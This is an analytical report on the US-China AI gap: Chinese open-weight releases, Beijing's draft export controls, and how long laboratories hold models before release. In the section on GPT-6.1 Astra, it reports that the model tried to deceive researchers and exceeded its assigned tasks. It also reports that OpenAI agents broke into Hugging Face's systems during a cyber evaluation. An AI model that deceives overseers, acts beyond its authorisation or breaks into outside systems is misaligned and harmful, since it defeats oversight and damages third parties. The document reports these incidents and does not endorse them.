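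A model's technical report can help forecasters see which ideas are likely to spread, although the model is also no guide to how good the next one will be. GenAI Assembling traces several parts of Kimi K3 to DeepSeek, including the conventional attention layers and the method for dividing work among experts. Moonshot improved on that method and published the result, along with parts of its infrastructure that other laboratories can use directly. Progress at Chinese laboratories is therefore linked. If DeepSeek finds a much cheaper way to train models and publishes it, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba could all benefit within months, so a forecaster who treated the four laboratories' chances of a breakthrough as independent would misjudge the odds. American laboratories can read the same reports, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about their own architectures.

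## Why do Chinese laboratories publish weights, and will they continue?

Moonshot let anyone download Kimi K3, its best model at the time, although the company is a start-up that needs revenue. Analysts suggest that Chinese laboratories may release models this way to win over foreign users who distrust Chinese services, attract researchers, share engineering work while chips are scarce, sell cloud computing, or please the government. Forecasters need to know which of these reasons matter most, because each implies a different point at which a laboratory would stop publishing.

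### How widely people use Chinese models

Most adoption figures come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used the site's internal records to study models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Chinese developers' models received 17.1 percent of the downloads and American developers' models 15.8 percent. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day, because automatic programs often fetch the same file repeatedly. More than half of the downloads were of models posted by unaffiliated individuals and international online groups, many of whom repackage companies' models. The count also includes image generators and other models that don't produce text.

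In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked only about 1,500 prominent language models and counted every request for a model file as a download. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads in total, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Among Chinese and American developers alone, the Chinese share is 61 percent, compared with 52 percent in the earlier study, so the Chinese lead is larger here, but by less than it first appears.

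Developers also build on Chinese models more than on any others. In February 2026, 70 percent of the new fine-tuned models that Lambert and Brand tracked had a Chinese base, compared with a widely quoted 63 percent for September 2025.

These figures are weak evidence about frontier models. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for about 82 percent of the Chinese downloads, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads in the study. Kimi K3 is more than 280 times as large as any model in that smaller group. When Lambert and Brand compared large models with others of similar size, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had fewer than expected.

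The leaders differ when models are ranked by actual use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese models handled 72.7 percent of the tokens going to the leading open models in January 2026, and DeepSeek had the largest share. Longpre and colleagues distrust this source because its selection of models and users is limited. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* cited data from the American company Databricks, dated 2 November 2026, in which Z.ai's GLM models had more than 60 percent of open-weight token use.

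### What the laboratories gain

Many foreign companies do not want to send their data to a Chinese company, and published weights let them run the models themselves. Openness has won Chinese laboratories trust and brand recognition abroad but cost them revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that chatbots and similar text services earn little in China, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth. But a foreign company that runs Kimi K3 on its own chips may pay Moonshot nothing, which helps explain why Moonshot's licence requires large companies that resell access to sign a separate agreement.

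One argument is that publishing weights helps laboratories recruit, because good researchers want others to see and use their work. Publishing does help a laboratory's reputation, as DeepSeek's first place in the Interconnects ranking showed. But ByteDance has assembled large research teams without publishing its best models, so openness can't be essential for hiring.

Sharing also saves work when chips are scarce. DeepSeek trained smaller versions of R1 from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 instead of pretraining new models, and Moonshot later borrowed parts of DeepSeek's design. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes this as compensating in software for hardware that China cannot buy. The article adds that open weights help Chinese chipmakers compete with Nvidia. A chipmaker can adapt its software to a published model without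 the developer's help. Exhibitors in Shanghai advertised their machines as ready for DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models.

A cloud company can give a model away and earn money from the computers that run it. According to *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, from the Korean news site OhmyNews, Tencent sells access to DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models alongside its own and hopes to profit from the cloud services around them. This option is less useful to Moonshot, which has to rent much of its computing power.

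The government encourages openness too. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes two feedback loops that could benefit China as a country. It was written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In the first loop, cheap open models attract developers, whose improvements attract more developers. In the second, factories and robots that use the models produce industrial data, which companies use to train better models. Luong argues that American chip controls have little effect on the second loop.

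The feedback loop among developers is weaker than it sounds, because a laboratory learns nothing from a private company that downloads its model and keeps the improvements secret. Factory data also helps a laboratory only if the factory shares it with that laboratory. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or was forced into it. The laboratory leaders Graylin met described their decisions as commercial, though they would have had little reason to tell American visitors otherwise.

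| Reason to publish | Once the laboratory leads | When it needs revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring foreign users | Continues while the distrust lasts | Publishes, but charges companies that resell the model |
| Attracting researchers | Matters less, because people want to join the leader | Papers and small models may be enough |
| Sharing engineering | Stops, because rivals gain more than it does | Shares tools and sells the best model |
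| Selling cloud services | Keeps the best model for its own cloud | Publishes small models to attract customers |
| Serving state policy | Depends on what Beijing wants by then | Continues if the state pays |

Beijing's preference for open release could change as Chinese models improve. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that China's leaders favour economic growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. On this view, a success like Kimi K3 makes restrictions more likely. The paper also warns that this pattern had become harder to apply by 2025, when leaders were confident about AI but worried about the economy.

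### Alibaba closes its best model again

Alibaba changed direction twice in 2026. On 3 August it released the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish the weights the following week (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). OhmyNews reports that this was the first time Alibaba had offered the weights of a Max model, the largest type in the Qwen family. About three months later, the company kept Qwen4-Max closed.

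Alibaba previewed Qwen4-Max without giving a parameter count, benchmark scores or a plan to publish weights. Customers could use it only through a monthly subscription costing 39 to 312 yuan (about $6 to $46), which also covered Alibaba's coding and office software. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba claimed better coding results than Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and promised smaller models in the series soon. The article mentions no independent tests.

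This looks like the behaviour of a company selling cloud services. Alibaba's revenue from AI products reached 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the third quarter, and it will have to pay for the 20 gigawatts of data centres it plans to build by 2032. In July, the laboratory leaders in Shanghai said Alibaba had closed some earlier models for business reasons. But that was before Qwen4-Max and before Beijing proposed new export rules, so their explanation may not apply to Qwen4-Max.

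Tencent also has a large cloud business but has been moving towards openness. In August it published a preview of its Hy4 model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and promised the weights of the finished version. A company with a less popular model gains more from giving it away, which may explain the difference. Baidu, China's leading search company, had long kept its Ernie models closed, but it published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in 2025, after DeepSeek's free models became popular. Z.ai has kept some of its 2026 GLM models closed but published GLM-5.2. Graylin reports that DeepSeek intends to stay open.

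Meta's history suggests that a laboratory may close its models even while it is losing ground. In Lambert and Brand's data, the share of new fine-tuned models based on Meta's Llama peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 percent by February 2026. Luong cites reports from late 2025 that Meta might keep its next flagship private, and Muse Spark, which succeeded Llama in 2026, was closed. Like Alibaba, Meta now keeps its flagship for its own services but still releases other models, such as Muse Glimmer, for developers to build on.

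### Was Beijing about to restrict open models?

In July 2026, well-informed people gave conflicting accounts of the government's plans. Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had spent a month in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, which relayed the story, reported that the limits could cover both open-weight and closed models, including unreleased ones. Two anonymous sources said it was unclear whether or when the limits would take effect. The Financial Times also reported that Beijing was considering restrictions. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) noted that nobody had seen an official draft. The options under discussion ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models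 inside China.

Yet the laboratory leaders whom Graylin met that month had reported no pressure to close their models, and Xi Jinping praised openness in his speech to the Shanghai conference. Kristy Loke, who wrote part of the same Shanghai report, took the speech as a long-term commitment and saw little incentive for a blanket ban. But Trivium China (2026) thought Xi had signalled possible new controls on the release of open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argued that Beijing wanted both openness and control but had not decided how to balance them. It also traced Xi's phrase "open source and openness" to the AI plan of 2017, so the wording was not a response to the models of 2026.

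Graylin offered three ways to reconcile the newspaper reports with what he had heard. The laboratories might not yet know about the plans, officials might disagree among themselves, or the restriction might be narrower than a general move to closed weights.

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that settles part of the question. They proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk explains that the licence requirement would cover a large model's weights, source code and training methods if the model passes any one of these thresholds:

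- Its training took at least 10^26 operations. No Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 all do.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, particular skills, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that would apply only to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Under this rule, a model trained mostly on public web pages might not need a licence.

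The ministry also proposed large exceptions. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's answers to journalists. Companies that publish AI technology as open source would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says would let them export almost as soon as they file a declaration. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through an app or an API without a licence, because the model would stay in China. Running such a model on computers abroad would count as an export.

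The draft best supports the explanation that the restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights. The draft is also milder than the options Reuters described, because it does not restrict foreign access to closed services. Ignorance is a poor explanation for Alibaba and Z.ai, which Reuters placed in the talks, though Graylin did not say which laboratories his contacts led. Officials may also have disagreed. The draft requires licences for weights but makes them automatic for open releases, which could well be a compromise, though outsiders can't see how officials reached it.

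There was still no final rule in early December. Public comments closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Companies have nevertheless had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. In November, the law firm Akin warned in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that it was still unsettled which activities companies must register.

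A social media account belonging to China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, the first reported cases, had registered smoothly and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The two approvals show that registration had not stopped open releases in its first week, but not what would happen to a model that worried officials. State media also had an interest in reassuring the industry.

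### Will the best models stay open?

ChinaTalk notes that the draft rule exempts published technology, which gives a company with a model above the thresholds an incentive to release it before the rule becomes final. Once the rule is final, the incentive could reverse, because a laboratory could sell access from China to a restricted model without a licence but would need one to publish the weights. That licence would be automatic only as long as the ministry wanted it to be.

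More models will soon come under the rule. No DeepSeek or Z.ai model had reached 2 trillion parameters in October, but Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 is supposed to have about 3 trillion, and Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion. Models could also face stricter treatment because of their cybersecurity abilities. The draft would ban exports of some AI technology for generating malicious code and require licences for some tools that find software flaws. These provisions set their own technical thresholds, and it isn't clear how officials would apply them to a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

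Chinese companies will probably keep publishing the weights of small and medium-sized models, which bring most of the downloads and cost little in lost sales. They are more likely to stop publishing their largest models, one company at a time, starting with those that own cloud businesses. DeepSeek is the most likely to keep publishing its largest models, since Graylin describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Whether Z.ai publishes GLM-5.5's weights will be a useful test, because Z.ai has shareholders and the model is above the proposed limit.

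### What closed flagships would do to estimates

If Chinese laboratories stop publishing the weights of their best models, outside estimates will tend to understate Chinese capability. Suppose a company's closed flagship matches an American model from three months earlier, while its best open-weight model matches one from seven months earlier. An analyst who tests only downloadable models will report a gap of seven months instead of three. Tom's Hardware came close to this mistake in November, when it based its nine-month projection for Chinese models on Mozilla's figure for open-weight ones. Using that figure was reasonable when the best Chinese models were open, but it became less so once Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max.

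The error is smaller when a closed model has a public API, because testers can still send it benchmark questions. A subscription tied to office and coding software makes large-scale testing harder, and a service limited to Chinese customers could make it almost impossible. If laboratories stopped publishing weights, forecasters would also lose the parameter counts they use to estimate training compute.

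If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing weights, estimates of their models' dangerous abilities would worsen most. American companies have switched off closed models' safeguards for testing by the American and British government institutes, but a Chinese company has little reason to do the same. Without the weights, the institutes might measure a model's refusals rather than what it can do.

If other Chinese companies follow Alibaba this winter and stop publishing the weights of their best models, scores for the best open-weight Chinese models may stop rising just as the American limits on offshore computing take effect. A forecaster who tracks only open-weight models could attribute the slowdown entirely to the limits, even though it came partly from companies withholding their best models. Tracking each company's open and closed models separately would help distinguish the two causes.

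## How long do laboratories hold models before release?

Tang Jie's worry that closed American models hide a wider gap between the two countries applies better to models that only a laboratory's own staff have used. Most published estimates of the gap compare release dates. To compare the models that laboratories have internally, a forecaster also needs to know how long each model was held before release.

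### Five dates that comparisons confuse

| Date | What happens | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | The developer stops changing the weights | Rarely public |
| First internal use | Staff begin working with the model | Claude Mythos Preview, 24 February |
| Limited preview | Selected outsiders get access | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April |
| General service | Any customer can use the model | Kimi K3, 16 July |
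| Publication of weights | Anyone can download the model | Kimi K3, 27 July |

Holding time is the period between a model's first internal use and its first release to anyone outside the laboratory, which for Mythos Preview was the limited preview. The public often waits much longer for access.

The end of training is hard to date because developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training and may let staff use one before training ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the version of 24 February as the "first early version", but most of the published test results come from the final snapshot. Staff may therefore have had a weaker model in February than partners received in April. scaling01 raised this doubt and used the April date when estimating the gap between the countries.

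Laboratories also use the word "preview" differently. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of partners. DeepSeek called its V4 release of 24 April a preview too, but anyone could use it, and gihyo.jp (2026) quotes the company's announcement that it was "officially live & open-sourced" that day. In August DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro. Willison (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that it was available only through an API at first, and that the weights followed.

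The updated version appeared 110 days after the preview. An analyst who took August as V4's release date would add 3.6 months to its estimated lag, even though CAISI had already tested the model in the spring. The two versions may also differ in ability, so each needs a separate score and date.

### Correcting a gap for holding time

Suppose an American and a Chinese model are equally capable. Let R be the number of months from the American release to the Chinese one, and let H(US) and H(CN) be the two holding times. The American laboratory had its model H(US) months before releasing it, and the Chinese laboratory had its model H(CN) months before releasing it. The gap in internal availability, G, is therefore

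G = R + H(US) − H(CN)

The correction is the difference between the two holding times, so it can be positive or negative. The table uses invented holding times and a release gap of five months.

| American holding time | Chinese holding time | Gap in internal availability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 3 months |

Working out the correction requires both the American and the Chinese holding times. If an American laboratory waits three months to release a model and its Chinese rival waits four, release dates overstate the American lead by a month.

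The release gap can also change just because holding times change. Suppose the internal gap stays at seven months and Chinese laboratories always wait one month. If American laboratories lengthen their wait from one month to three, the release gap falls from seven months to five. To outsiders, China would appear to be catching up, although neither country had changed its pace of development. This could explain some of the narrowing reported in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic added new checks and restrictions to their strongest models that year.

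The formula assumes that the laboratory had the released capability from the first day of internal use. If the laboratory kept improving the model before release, the holding time overstates how long it had that capability in private.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had not done for earlier models. Staff received the early version on 24 February, and Anthropic announced the limited preview on 7 April, 42 days later.

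In between, testers found that the model could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without help. Anthropic decided to offer it only to partners who would use it for cyber defence. The company says its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules, did not require this restriction. Forecasters could not have predicted the delay from the published policy alone.

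Anthropic said in April that it hoped to give everyone models of this level once it had strong enough safeguards. It released Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after the limited preview and 105 days after staff first used Mythos Preview. The 105 days are how long the public waited for roughly that level of ability, not how long Anthropic held Fable 5, which is a newer model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models.

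Anthropic said some customers tried Fable 5 before its launch. Dianne Penn, who manages research products there, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company had also run internal safety evaluations and had outsiders attack the model's safeguards.

The public's wait also depends on the subject. When Fable 5 detects certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, it passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8, so ordinary users get roughly the older model's hacking ability. In November Anthropic still offered the newer Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That was more than eight months after staff first used Mythos Preview. Anthropic also withdrew Mythos 5 for a time because of US export controls, and later restored it for a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

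Under scaling01's national trend, a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on 7 March 2027. The forward-looking gap then has three possible values, which differ considerably depending on the starting date.

| Starting date in 2026 | Months until 7 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| 24 February, first internal use of Mythos Preview | 12.4 |
| 7 April, limited preview | 11.0 |
| 9 June, release of Fable 5 | 8.9 |

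scaling01 put Fable 5 at 160 points, close enough to make the last row a fair comparison. The first row still mixes an American internal date with a Chinese release date. To estimate the gap between the laboratories, a forecaster would have to subtract the future Chinese model's holding time from the 12.4 months.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's public posts about Astra's safety don't give such an exact date, but they do show the minimum time the company held the model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, described internal evaluations from the previous few days. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework. The release began on 3 September, so at least 27 days passed between the first known internal evaluation and outside access.

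According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organisations received Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users were to get it within days. OpenAI held back the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for longer, offering them initially to a small group of testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's handling of Mythos. The comparison fits the cyber abilities but not the wider release, because Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to ordinary customers.

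Part of Astra's delay came from slower development. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it improved its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the pause affected some of Astra's training.

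Forecasters should treat a pause in training differently from a wait before release. If OpenAI pauses training for two weeks, it delays both the finished model and its release by two weeks. OpenAI still holds the finished model for the same length of time, and a Chinese rival that keeps working gains two weeks. If OpenAI instead finishes the model and tests it for two weeks, it can use the model internally during that time, so only the gap between the two laboratories' releases shrinks.

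According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra and similar models must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. Holding time excludes any delay from this evaluation, as well as Anthropic's 24-hour review.

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it in late September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks (relayed in Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI said the model had not been good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done (quoted in Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

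For about seven weeks, OpenAI had a model that it had expected to be a major improvement on anything it sold. This was only partly a hidden lead, because a model that goes beyond its instructions may solve harder problems than its predecessor and still be less useful for work done without supervision.

GPT-6.1 Astra has no holding time because OpenAI never released it. Nor does another unreleased OpenAI model that, according to Fortune (2026), played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in and that the company has since deactivated. An average based only on released models would omit both, although they are the clearest examples of capability that outsiders could not use. This selection bias makes American laboratories seem to hold back less than they do.

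### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened it to customers on 16 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company published the weights and technical report 11 days later, on 27 July. Those 11 days mattered to people who wanted to run the model themselves, but they don't count towards its holding time, which ended when customers got access.

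The start date is harder to establish. If the US agencies are right that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5, Moonshot cannot have finished the model before Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so it held the finished version for less than 37 days. If they are wrong, this limit does not apply. Moonshot's staff could also have used earlier versions before 9 June, as Anthropic's staff used an early Mythos Preview.

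The evidence suggests that DeepSeek did not release V4 as soon as it was ready. Muller (2026), in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, calls V4 "long-awaited". The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek had worked with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon to make the model run well on their hardware. The engineers would have needed at least the model's design before April, but they could have done much of this work while DeepSeek was still training V4, so the report doesn't establish how long DeepSeek held the finished model.

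The Next Web also says that DeepSeek deliberately timed V4's release for about a year after R1's. But R1 came out in January 2025, 15 months before V4, so an anniversary is a poor explanation for the timing.

Other Chinese delays don't establish that laboratories are holding back finished models. Z.ai has delayed GLM-5.5, but nobody has reported that a finished version is awaiting release. Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max, although it has not published the model's weights. Chinese officials are reportedly interested in limiting exports of unreleased models, but this doesn't show that any laboratory had a stronger one in reserve.

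### How registration can lengthen the Chinese wait

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have required companies to complete a security assessment and file with regulators before offering the mainland public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. This covers most general chatbots. The rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a company's staff can use a model before the company has registered a service.

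Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, after regulators approved it. That five-and-a-half-month wait is a poor guide to 2026, because regulators were still writing the rules when Baidu presented the chatbot. Companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot have now run public chatbots for years, and updating a registered service may take much less time than registering a new one.

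Registration can also delay a model without outsiders knowing. Baidu's wait was visible because the company had announced Ernie Bot before it was approved. If a laboratory waits for approval before announcing its model, the launch appears immediate, and the wait becomes a hidden part of the holding time. In the formula, a longer Chinese wait reduces the gap in internal availability, so forecasters who add an American safety delay to the release gap should also consider a Chinese regulatory delay.

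The rules are less of an obstacle to publishing weights or serving customers abroad, since they concern services for the mainland public. A laboratory could in principle release a model overseas before putting it in its Chinese chatbot. The separate export registration that began in October affects foreign releases, but the first reported cases suggest it adds days rather than months.

### Do Chinese laboratories release at once?

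Many people assume that Chinese laboratories publish a model as soon as they finish it, while American ones keep their best work to themselves. scaling01 argues more carefully that American laboratories test for safety more thoroughly, which could add another month to the gap, and that in July they were probably also holding back their strongest models because the law on releasing them was uncertain.

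The American half of the argument has good support. OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before releasing it, Anthropic held Mythos Preview for 42 days, and OpenAI evaluated Astra for at least 27 days. But scaling01 also presumed in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished training GPT-6 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, which fits that guess. OpenAI's account of pausing some of Astra's training suggests that in July it was still working on GPT-6 rather than withholding a finished model.

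The evidence for Chinese laboratories is much weaker, because a launch without a prior announcement looks the same whether the model waited one day or three months. American waits are easier to see because OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about the risks of their models before general release. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek has given a comparable timeline for the models discussed here. Chinese laboratories publish less safety testing, which suggests a shorter wait, but companies also hold models for other reasons.

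Product schedules can delay a release in either country. A company may want to launch at a conference, before a share sale or in response to a rival. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The timing alone doesn't show that either company was holding back a finished model.

A shortage of chips could lead Chinese laboratories to delay a launch until they can serve enough customers, or to release the weights so that other companies can provide the computing power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 without enough capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions after three days. Moonshot published the weights a week later, which let others host the model. This suggests that Moonshot would rather release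 early and turn customers away than wait for chips, though a company such as Alibaba, which wants to keep customers on its own cloud, might decide differently.

American laboratories need chips for their safeguards too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. A large American developer can more easily spare that computing, but it still has to set up the monitoring system before launch.

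Ignoring these differences can make the American lead appear to collapse. Kimi K3's launch, for example, does not contradict Dario Amodei's estimate in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* cites this estimate and treats the launch as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink, because Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models on important benchmarks ten weeks later. But the estimate was about cyber capabilities, and Kimi K3 did far worse than the best American models in the government institutes' simulated attack. Anthropic also kept its strongest cyber capabilities from the public, and its staff had been using Mythos Preview for 142 days when Kimi K3 appeared.

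The cases here are separate examples, not a systematic sample, so they can't give a reliable average for either country. scaling01 knew an internal date only for Mythos Preview among the models compared, and therefore used public dates for all of them, which is better than correcting only the American side.

A correction of about one month in America's favour seems reasonable for the most capable models of 2026, though it could be anything from one month in China's favour to three in America's. It would be three months in America's favour if an American laboratory held a model as long as OpenAI held o3 and a Chinese laboratory held its own for about a month. It would be one month in China's favour if a Chinese laboratory spent an extra month on approval or on finding chips. If the gap between releases is five months, the gap between the laboratories would then be about six, with a range of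 four to eight. The range would narrow considerably if Moonshot or DeepSeek published when its staff first used each new model.

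## How have past forecasts fared, and how much did their sources matter?

Correcting for holding time changes an estimate of the gap by about a month, whereas some older forecasts of Chinese AI were wrong by a year or more. Those forecasters usually explained enough of their reasoning to show which evidence misled them.

In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview, Ding said Western observers kept overestimating China, partly because they took its 2017 AI plan as proof of leadership. They had also been impressed by Wu Dao 2.0, a very large Chinese model with no accompanying paper or public service. Ding and a co-author had reviewed 26 language models and found that Chinese laboratories took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

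Ding was probably right about those models, but his review stopped in 2022, and the gap then shrank. Epoch AI puts the average gap for 2023 to 2025 at seven months. Ding also suggested that censorship rules might push Chinese companies away from public chatbots and towards business software, and he thought China was missing the benefits of open-source development. Chinese companies have since launched many public chatbots, and their open-weight models have become the most downloaded in the world.

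In February 2024, NathanBarnard (2024) went further in *China-AI forecasts*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of AI. He called it "very unlikely" that China could seriously challenge Western companies in the race to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy, without major political reform. He argued from economic history and left Chinese AI itself for a later post. Of 53 rich countries and territories that were neither oil states nor microstates, he counted only two that weren't democracies, Singapore and Hong Kong. One reader objected that China's coastal provinces, with 480 million people, were already rich enough to support advanced technology. Another expected China to build AGI within about a year of an American laboratory, by gathering its scattered chips for one big training run once the method leaked.

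In November 2024 the blogger Gwern wrote that China had no Manhattan Project for AI and that "There is no race". Larks (2024) reposted the argument in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Gwern credited it to Steve Hsu, a podcaster just back from China, and described officials and investors as too complacent to spend heavily on AGI. A reader then posted Hsu's transcript, in which Hsu instead described national plans to build data centres and to "stay abreast" of AI. Hsu later confirmed that government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier. People who quoted Gwern's version therefore repeated a claim about China's intentions that its supposed source rejected.

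The table adds *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of that year, and a conditional forecast from Anthropic's *2028* (2026). It also includes a podcast remark by Connor Leahy, who campaigns on AI risk, quoted in the 2025 LessWrong post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*

| Forecast | Evidence behind it | Position in early December 2026 | Direction of error |
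|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, June 2023: China trails by 1.5 to 2 years | Review of 26 models, 2020 to 2022 | Average lag of 7 months from 2023 to 2025 | Too low on China if read as a forecast |
| Leahy, about 2023: no appreciable risk from non-Western countries | Which companies were then pursuing AGI | DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 close to the frontier | Too low on China |
| NathanBarnard, February 2024: serious Chinese challenge very unlikely | Economic growth and institutions | No Chinese overall lead, but a lag of months | Too low on China so far |
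| Gwern, November 2024: no race, and China follows within two years | Second-hand account of a trip | No visible crash programme, and a lag of months | Right about following, too slow on the pace |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: China six months behind in mid-2026 | Computing estimates and R1's release date | Most estimates between 3 and 7 months | Close |
| *AI 2027*: Beijing starts merging its laboratories in mid-2026 | The authors' judgement and wargames | Laboratories still competing | Too high on state control |
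| *AI 2027*: China steals American weights in early 2027 | Security polls and wartime spy rates | Not yet due | Open |
| Anthropic, May 2026: possible American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Chip estimates, press reports, Chinese executives | Not yet due | Open |

A forecast in early 2025 that the gap would stay at its recent average of seven months would have been about right for 2026, and would have done as well as any of these forecasts. *AI 2027* also predicted that the gap would stay roughly constant until the theft, so its close result is modest evidence of skill.

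### Why DeepSeek R1 surprised people

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model of similar ability. Anyone still expecting a lag of one or two years had to revise that estimate. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the true gap was longer than a month, because OpenAI had probably had a model as good as R1 for some time before releasing o1.

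Both DeepSeek and its model were unexpected. A reader of the LessWrong post recalled that almost nobody had heard of the company before its V3 model, and that the best available forecast would have been that some unknown Chinese laboratory would soon do something great. Many people also misread the $5.6 million training cost figure, which made the achievement look like a Chinese breakthrough in efficiency. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, later judged in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that neither DeepSeek nor Kimi K2 was strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in efficiency.

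People who read Chinese had some warning from Liang Wenfeng's interviews with Waves in 2023 and 2024. The interviews showed that DeepSeek was serious and didn't need quick profits, but readers couldn't tell from them whether or when it would succeed.

Other Chinese evidence was about the wrong company. A reader of *China-AI forecasts*, citing Chinese sources, wrote that Baidu's model probably matched GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4, and that China's technology leaders didn't take AGI seriously. According to Zhang Chi, even ByteDance's Seed team was satisfied with its own model until it saw DeepSeek's.

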